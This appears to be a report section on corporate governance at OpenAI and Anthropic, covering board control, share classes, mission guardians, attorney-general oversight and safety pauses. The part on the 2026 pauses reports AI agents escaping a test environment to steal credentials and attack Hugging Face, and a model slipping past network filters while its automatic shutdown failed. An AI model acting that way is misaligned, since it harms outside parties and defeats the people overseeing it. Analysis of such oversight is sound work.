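Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI but helped to change its board in less than a week, which outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta cannot do with the votes they have. The money Microsoft had already spent gave it a motive to intervene, but its influence came from what OpenAI still needed and from its ability to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. An index fund has no comparable influence over a listed company. It usually buys its shares from other investors, so the company loses no money if the fund sells them, and the fund cannot offer jobs to the company's engineers.

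Microsoft used its influence to keep the team together and protect its investment. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors Microsoft suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. Investors in this position could in principle demand more careful testing, but in November 2023 they wanted stability and the return of a commercially successful chief executive.

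The old directors had almost nobody on their side. They had the legal authority to remove Altman and appoint a successor, but they could not make people work for that successor. They would have been in a stronger position with support from a few senior researchers, a second supplier of computing power, or a public authority that could examine their evidence. According to TIME, Toner and McCauley later argued that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit and that governments must take an active part. During the crisis, Anthropic's general counsel had to reassure its investors that the same thing could not happen there.

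OpenAI's new board set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and strengthened its policy on conflicts of interest. In March 2024 it added three directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, and Altman rejoined the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of the subject. During 2024 OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams, including Campbell's. The old board might have objected, but it would still have needed managers and staff willing to carry out its decision.

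## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation that appoints the directors

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which can sell ordinary shares and list on a stock exchange. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company but appoints all the directors, who are supposed to pursue the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Foundation's role is therefore to guard that mission, although it also has a financial stake in the company worth almost $200 billion.

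### Ordinary shares and Class N shares

Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company with no cap on profits, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. That December, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control and focus on charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities in their states. They pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in May 2025 it changed its plan.

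OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership when the reorganisation closed:

- OpenAI Foundation: 26%, worth about $130 billion
- Microsoft: about 27%
- Current and former employees and other investors: 47%

When OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits, the Foundation lost its claim to all profits above the cap. In exchange it received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not published how many shares the Foundation could receive. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers, policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money.

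The Foundation controls the board through a separate class of stock, Class N, which only the Foundation holds and which carries the right to appoint directors. It could therefore sell every ordinary share it owns and still choose the whole board. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

### Whether other shareholders can remove a director

The Foundation can remove any of the company's directors at any time. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, under a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The same clause prevents shareholders other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

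If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against the removal, the proportion of the other shares needed is:

- When the reorganisation closed: 66.7 ÷ 74 = 90%
- After the March 2026 fundraising: 66.7 ÷ 77.7 = 86%

Employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% at closing, so they could not have removed a director without Microsoft's support. The threshold will become easier to reach as OpenAI issues shares that dilute the Foundation's stake. If that stake fell to 10%, for example, removal would require 74% of the other shareholders' votes.

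Winning such a vote would achieve little, because the Foundation would name the replacements. The company's board had nine members by September 2026, so shareholders could remove three in a year. Engine No. 1 put forward rival candidates at ExxonMobil, but only the Foundation can put forward candidates at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain still warns that investors could use the clause against directors they think care too much about the mission. A director might act more cautiously under that threat, even if the vote was unlikely to succeed.

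Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports evidence that the law professor David Schizer gave for the plaintiff in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Under bylaws from October 2025, dismissal requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Sam Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so six of the other eight would have to agree. The 2023 dismissal would have met this threshold, because all three non-employee directors voted for it. A majority of the Foundation's directors might still be able to remove Altman by first replacing company directors who wanted to keep him.

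### What the attorneys general required

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances. She and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the reorganisation in return for about 20 commitments. The most important one overrides the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance shareholders' interests against other interests. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If a three-month safety delay would cost shareholders $5 billion, the directors may not count that loss as a reason to release the model sooner.

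The mission is broad, however, so directors can still use commercial arguments to interpret it. A director could sincerely argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the market, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for safety research. The rule also applies only to safety and security issues, which leaves other decisions to the ordinary balancing test. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of where the mission and profit could conflict. Since OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue, outsiders cannot tell how much the rule covers.

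Several other commitments protect the Foundation's position:

- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or a material part of its assets, or create most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
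- Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, and only independent directors may sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

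The notice period gives California time to object or go to court, but does not give it a veto.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's power over individual models lies with its Safety and Security Committee. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. No other body in this report with a duty to put the public first has such an explicit power to stop a product. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees but cannot vote, and the company must give him any safety information its directors receive.

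*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that, under OpenAI's internal policy, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee does not normally make this decision and has to intervene if it disagrees.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality. It would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted and what worried the committee. Management may have accepted the requests because it respects the committee's authority, or because short delays matter little to the company.

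A September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board and a contract between the Foundation and the company define the committee's authority. OpenAI has published neither document. The attorneys general's terms give the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops and releases models, but they expressly mention halting only releases. It is therefore unclear whether the committee could order the company to stop training a model.

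The committee also appears to be short of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than it seems to. But a committee without its own experts has to rely on tests and summaries from the people whose work it is checking, as the directors did in 2023.

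### Who paused training in August and September 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

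In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it started again on 28 August. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this internal policy had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

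The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools, until it had checked its repairs. The work resumed on 1 October.

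Management appears to have ordered both pauses. Altman described the August pause as the company's decision, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters on it. OpenAI also announced the September pause as its own decision. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a description of its procedures from November, OpenAI writes that it is "pausing internal training" when it needs more time. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations and that the committee may oversee them. Kolter and his colleagues may have asked for a pause in private, but nothing published suggests that the company paused on their orders.

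The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes accept a costly delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays to research. But because the managers chose to pause, the pauses did not test whether the Foundation could stop managers who wanted to continue. Managers apparently also decided when it was safe to resume.

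OpenAI itself wrote the policy behind the August pause. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own published framework. Not For Private Gain found that the new document omits the promise to stop development when a model reaches the critical level. That promise remains in the older policy, so although OpenAI kept it in August, it would not have faced those penalties for breaking it.

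Some decisions must be made too quickly for any board committee to make them. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A committee of part-time directors could not have helped that day, but it could have insisted months earlier that the company test the shutdown system.

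The federal government has also intervened in a release, though it held no shares or board seats in OpenAI. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns.

### The same people on both boards

When the reorganisation closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the boards were "virtually identical" and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI.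 Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano's arrival brought the Foundation's board to eleven members, so removing one of the company's directors ordinarily takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would need support from at least four people who also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain argues that if those people care mainly about the company, the Foundation's power over the company's board is "effectively meaningless". In that case, Class N shares would mostly protect the present directors from large investors and hostile bids. OpenAI was reportedly considering such powers in early 2025 as a defence against a takeover by Musk.

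The directors' outside interests add to the concern. By Not For Private Gain's count in September, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. The company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence. The Foundation also gains if OpenAI's value grows, since its grants depend on its shares and the warrant pays out only after very fast growth. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

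OpenAI responds that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because a separate board that met a few times a year would know less about the company, and the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that they could not trust what management told them. But Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without being members. If observer rights give them enough information to oversee safety, more of the Foundation's directors could be observers rather than members of the company's board.

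The attorneys general accepted the overlap and added safeguards. Besides the two separate directors, they required everyone who serves on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training may help a conscientious director who is unsure which duty applies, but it will do little to influence one who has already decided that what is good for the company is good for the mission.

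### Who supervises the Foundation

The company's shareholders have no vote on the Foundation's board, and members of the public cannot remove its directors. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Voters in Delaware and California elect the two attorneys general who can enforce the directors' duties on behalf of those beneficiaries.

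The attorneys general have more power over OpenAI than they would over an ordinary AI company. They can sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission, and Not For Private Gain says this could in principle include failing to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons. California can also enforce its agreement with OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. Unlike the shareholders who can enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, an attorney general needs no minimum stake and doesn't share in the profits.

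Both offices have already influenced OpenAI, which abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control after they intervened. After the deal, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) reports that California, responding to a records request, told a coalition of nonprofits that it was investigating OpenAI.

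Supervising a model release would be much harder than reviewing a reorganisation. Jennings spent a year reviewing the reorganisation, but a release decision may take days. Under the agreement, members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior company managers meet them quarterly. California may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, but not safety tests. Unless the state pays for its own experts, it will probably learn that a release was reckless only after something has gone wrong. The agreement also records OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue in California, which might make the state reluctant to press the company too hard.

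### The planned listing

OpenAI had confidentially filed draft listing documents with the SEC by July 2026. *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* (Cousins, 2026) reports an expected value of more than $1 trillion. In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The chief executives of two banks that are OpenAI customers had joined both of its boards in July: David Vélez of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Robin Vince of BNY, an American bank that holds securities for other institutions. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) treats the appointments as preparation for a listing. Taylor said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

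If the present terms remain in place, people who buy the shares will be unable to elect any directors. OpenAI would presumably be a controlled company, like Meta and SpaceX, though its agreement with California would still require a majority of independent directors. Index funds would have to buy the shares anyway, as they did SpaceX's. The terms could change before the listing, since the Foundation can consent to weaker Class N rights after giving California notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

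EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, wrote to the SEC asking it to make OpenAI disclose the risks of this structure. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the coalition, want the SEC to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI discloses them. They warn that investors would be buying shares in a company controlled by a charity that must put its mission before the share price, while the company's rivals have no such duty. They also argue that no independent appraiser confirmed the Foundation received a fair price for what it gave up, so a court might later order the company to hand over more shares.

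The claim about price is open to dispute. OpenAI says that the Foundation's board had independent financial advisers, and Moelis separately advised Delaware. California accepted the deal partly on OpenAI's assurance that it was financially fair to the nonprofit, but reserved its rights if the information it had relied on proved wrong. OpenAI (2025) had told Bonta, in response to an earlier petition from nonprofits, that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

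The coalition is asking the SEC, which protects investors, to treat a protection for the public as a financial risk. It is a risk to shareholders because the committee could halt OpenAI's most profitable model, and the directors would not be allowed to weigh the lost revenue. Fuller disclosure could also help people who own no shares. If the SEC required OpenAI to publish the committee's contract and define what counts as a safety decision, outsiders could check whether the committee's power extends to training.

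## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and public shareholders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A mission guardian called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, the Trust has no financial stake in the company it guards. Public shareholders can vote on the other three directors, but Anthropic's seven founders, who left OpenAI to start the company, can outvote them.

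The public paid $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the public offering at about $81 billion, and a private sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion. The banks' extra shares brought the total to nearly $120 billion. The public paid roughly $93 billion of that, more than SpaceX raised in June.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock. Lichtenberg points out that only one was for sale to the public.

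| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
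| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |

The general vote covers the other three directors and any other matter put to shareholders as a whole, including shareholder proposals. The Trust does not take part in it, and the founders' share carries no vote on the Trust's four directors.

At Alphabet and Meta, founders have ten votes for each of their special shares, so they give up votes if they sell those shares. Anthropic's Class F share carries a fixed percentage of the votes. If there are 10 billion Class A shares, it carries about 10.04 billion votes, and that rises to 20.08 billion if Anthropic issues another 10 billion shares. The founders therefore keep their majority however many shares the company sells.

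The founders needed this kind of arrangement because they own little of the company. Chief executive Dario Amodei held about 2% before the listing, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options. Together they had 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the listing price, or about 9% of the company if it was worth the $1.5 trillion that investors expected in October.

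Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, have no general vote because they hold Class N shares. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before counting the banks' extra shares. The buyers in the private sale also hold Class N shares: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. These shares generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer, who can then vote, but only as part of the 49.9%.

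A shareholder proposal that the founders oppose can win at most 49.9% of the vote, even if every Class A share supports it. Doubling the published result therefore gives roughly the level of support among Class A holders. The federal rule on repeat proposals, if it survives, would work better at Anthropic than at Alphabet. Its thresholds of 5%, 15% and 25% of the total vote equal about 10%, 30% and 50% of Anthropic's Class A vote.

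### How the founders use their vote

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose seven members are Amodei, his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Each has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four members can therefore control the general vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

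If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A holders in proportion. Seven people voting yes or no will always produce a majority, so this rule matters mainly if someone abstains or leaves. If six founders remain and split three to three on a proposal that 60% of the Class A votes support, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favor, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. A fund manager with 5% of the Class A shares would normally have 2.5% of the general vote, but in a deadlock it would in effect have 5%.

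The founders added this share late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the filing, found no founder share in the first draft, which left control with the Trust. The lawyer also notes that the share has no time limit, so it could outlast the seven years that the Council of Institutional Investors recommends.

It ends once most of the founders have gone. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving three years. Public shareholders would then decide who filled the three seats outside the Trust's control. But if one of those seats came up each year, a challenger would need three annual meetings to win them all and would still face four directors elected by the Trust. The Trust, rather than public shareholders, would therefore have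 the most power after the founders left.

### What the Trust can do

Anthropic's essay *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough, because it would not make the company's directors accountable to the public. The Trust is supposed to provide that accountability by choosing most of the directors.

The Trust acquired this power slowly. In late 2023 it elected one of five directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Five weeks later Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had also chosen, stepped down. According to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, that left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. The listing documents give the Trust four of seven seats, although one of the four needs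 an additional approval.

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. A company spokesperson said so in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. They can advise the company and choose directors.

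Suppose the trustees believed a new model was too dangerous to release and Amodei disagreed. They could take their concerns to the board, where the Trust's four directors are a majority. If all four agreed with the trustees, they could ordinarily block the release or dismiss Amodei. If the directors sided with Amodei, the trustees could replace them, but the new directors would have to study the evidence and reach their own view. This could take weeks, and the model might already be on sale by then. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

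It is also unclear who at Anthropic normally has the final say on a risky release. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule leaving the decision to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The trustees have less direct access to evidence than the directors, because the Trust is separate from the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the original design required Anthropic to notify the Trust of certain key actions. The trustees would learn little from notice of a major transaction about how a model behaved in testing, and would depend on managers and the directors they had elected for that information. OpenAI's directors complained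 in 2023 that they could not rely on what management told them, even though they attended board meetings.

Existing trustees fill the trust's five positions by majority vote. One position was vacant at the time of the listing. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, so a trustee who disagrees with the others could presumably lose the position within a year. The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally require the committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company. The advance notice gives management a chance to object but doesn't give the committee a veto.

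The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Frazier thought this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Members of the public have no obvious way to hold Anthropic's trustees to their duties. In the 2023 design, the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Two elected attorneys general are responsible for holding OpenAI's Foundation to its duties.

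### Who can override the Trust

Anthropic's rules have always allowed its trustees to be overruled. In 2023, the company called the Trust an experiment and provided that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by a critic who obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware, found that changes to the Trust had to meet a "Transfer Approval Threshold". Later accounts often put the majority at 85%. At that threshold, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could have blocked a change by withholding their support.

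The 85% figure predates the founders' and employees' special shares, so it is a poor guide to the present rules. After a close reading of the October prospectus, Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker similarly reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

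- **The founders** cannot do it alone. If the ordinary rule of Founder LLC applies, four of them can commit the founders' side.
- **The employees** vote through their Class E shares, which exist for a few matters of this kind. Their consent protects the Trust against the founders.
- **Public shareholders** have at most 49.9% of any general vote. The prospectus warns that they cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote", so in a general vote they could not end the Trust against the founders' wishes.
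- **The trustees** can use their board majority to resist. Under Delaware's usual rule a charter amendment also needs the board's approval, so the three directors outside the Trust's control would have to win over at least one of its four.

The employees' role is the most unusual part. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had no vote, but they reversed the board's dismissal of Altman by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal part in a similar decision. If the Trust's directors dismissed Amodei and most employees opposed them, the founders and staff could override the Trust under the charter, and might not need to threaten to leave. But if the trustees persuaded the employees that the dismissal was right, the founders could not override them. OpenAI's directors did not try to persuade their staff before they dismissed Altman.

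Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission acquires the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though these do little to compel caution.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter, the law professors who objected to OpenAI's old board, think a mission guardian can endanger investors. They call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company.

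Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To reassure the founders, it agreed to an independent board that would look after the brand's social mission and choose its own members. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel occupies. Several American states with laws that penalise boycotts of Israel sold their Unilever investments or stopped buying new ones. Unilever's shareholders bore the cost of the decision, although they had not elected the board and could not remove it.

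A year later, Unilever got around the independent board by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, which went on selling the ice cream in the occupied territories. The board sued, and the two sides settled. In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking about the war in Gaza. The board was able to embarrass Unilever and cause it losses, but it could not stop the sales because Unilever controlled the assets.

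An AI developer's guardian could impose much larger costs. If it held back a model that would have earned $50 billion, investors would bear the whole loss. A purpose such as benefiting humanity is also broad enough to justify almost any of the guardian's decisions.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's mainly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust, a power that Fortune called a "kill switch". OpenAI's investors have no such power over the Foundation. Fried and Reiter did not think the kill switch had removed the tension between mission and profit, but it gave investors recourse if the trustees went too far.

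The final structure weakens this argument. Public investors cannot use the kill switch against the founders' wishes, and Amazon and Google, the largest partners, have no say in a general vote. The people who can overrule the Trust are the company's own founders and employees. An investor who fears that the trustees and founders will together sacrifice too much profit has less protection than Fried and Reiter described.

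Still, the founders and employees have strong financial reasons to stop the Trust's directors from sacrificing profit needlessly. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price. If the directors held back a profitable model for no good reason, the people able to override them would lose a great deal of money. Investors who worry about Ben & Jerry's risk can take some comfort from this.

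People who worry about unsafe AI should find it less comforting, because the founders and employees would lose just as much money if the trustees had an excellent reason to hold the model back. They are the kind of superstakeholders that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned about. Such people overrode the board in practice at OpenAI, and Anthropic's charter gives them the formal power to do so.

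### Founder control and the trustees' expertise

Anthropic defends the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Because the founders hold a majority of the general vote, they can make such decisions without fearing a campaign like the one at ExxonMobil.

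Dividing the vote among seven founders makes Anthropic less dependent on one person's judgement than SpaceX is. But the seven have worked closely together since before they left OpenAI, owe much of their wealth to the company, and include its chief executive and his sister. They are likely to agree more often than seven strangers would.

The seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. At the listing price that is about $113 billion, which leaves each founder with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal reasons to put profit ahead of safety, although a founder who cares about a charity may still want the shares it holds to rise. Founders can sometimes keep the votes on shares they give away. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

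Founder control helps safety only if the founders stay careful. The share gives them no power over the Trust's four directors, so it mainly lets them outvote public investors, whether those investors want more speed or more caution. If the founders became reckless, the Trust would be the remaining check inside the company, and they would need only their employees' support to overrule it.

Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI safety. The first five included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who is now on the board of OpenAI's Foundation, but he had left the Trust by 2026. When Kingston reviewed the Trust before the listing, it had three members: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they might represent concerns about foreign policy and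 economic disruption well, but were weaker on the danger of people losing control of AI. However, Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would cause human extinction.

Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from the prospectus, writing that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". On Anthropic's board, the lead independent director is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and neither member of the safety and risk committee made a career in AI research.

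People like these bring useful experience. Directors' lack of board experience was part of the trouble at OpenAI in 2023. Someone who has run a central bank or a drug company has had to make decisions under pressure from people who wanted a different outcome, and Narasimhan's industry has to show regulators that its products are safe. An experienced director can also hire technical advisers, but it is hard to know when to ask for them. A director who can't tell whether a test result is alarming will depend on Anthropic's own researchers to raise the alarm, and the most senior of those researchers are founders.

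### Suppliers with shares but no votes

Anthropic's partners are in a position similar to Microsoft's at OpenAI in 2023. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through others.

The suppliers' influence comes from their contracts. Rijo reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. After buying about $10 billion of shares in the listing, Google still had $10 billion of conditional financing to provide. AMD agreed to buy shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and Broadcom offered $42 billion of loans at 9% interest to help pay for equipment. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. But if a long safety delay reduced revenue, some of the money could be at risk even if no supplier objected to the delay.

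The listing made this less urgent. Anthropic expected to raise about $117 billion after fees, enough to pay the roughly $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from 30 September without growing. But its total commitments, nearly all for computing and spread over a much longer period, came to roughly $900 billion, and it will need far more revenue or new investment to pay the rest.

### The delay of November 2026

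Eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time to improve its security and its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller research projects would continue.

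Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

This went further than investors had reason to expect. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down alone, because it thought other measures would work only if the whole industry took part. In his reading, Anthropic also said that it would lose to its competitors if it did not use AI to speed up its own research. A month later, the company accepted a delay without waiting for its competitors to agree.

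The decision appears to have come from management. Amodei announced it as chief executive, and the Trust has no authority to order a delay in training. Directors elected by the Trust may have encouraged it, and managers may have acted partly because they knew what those directors would want. But as with OpenAI's pauses in August and September, a delay that managers favoured does not show whether anyone could have forced one on them.

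Shareholders had few ways to respond. Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company, and when it does, the founders could defeat any resolution against the delay. Investors who disliked the decision could sell, but a fall in the share price would not reduce the money Anthropic had already raised. Many of the largest holders could not have sold much, because lock-up agreements bar most pre-listing shareholders from selling for 180 days, with some earlier releases.

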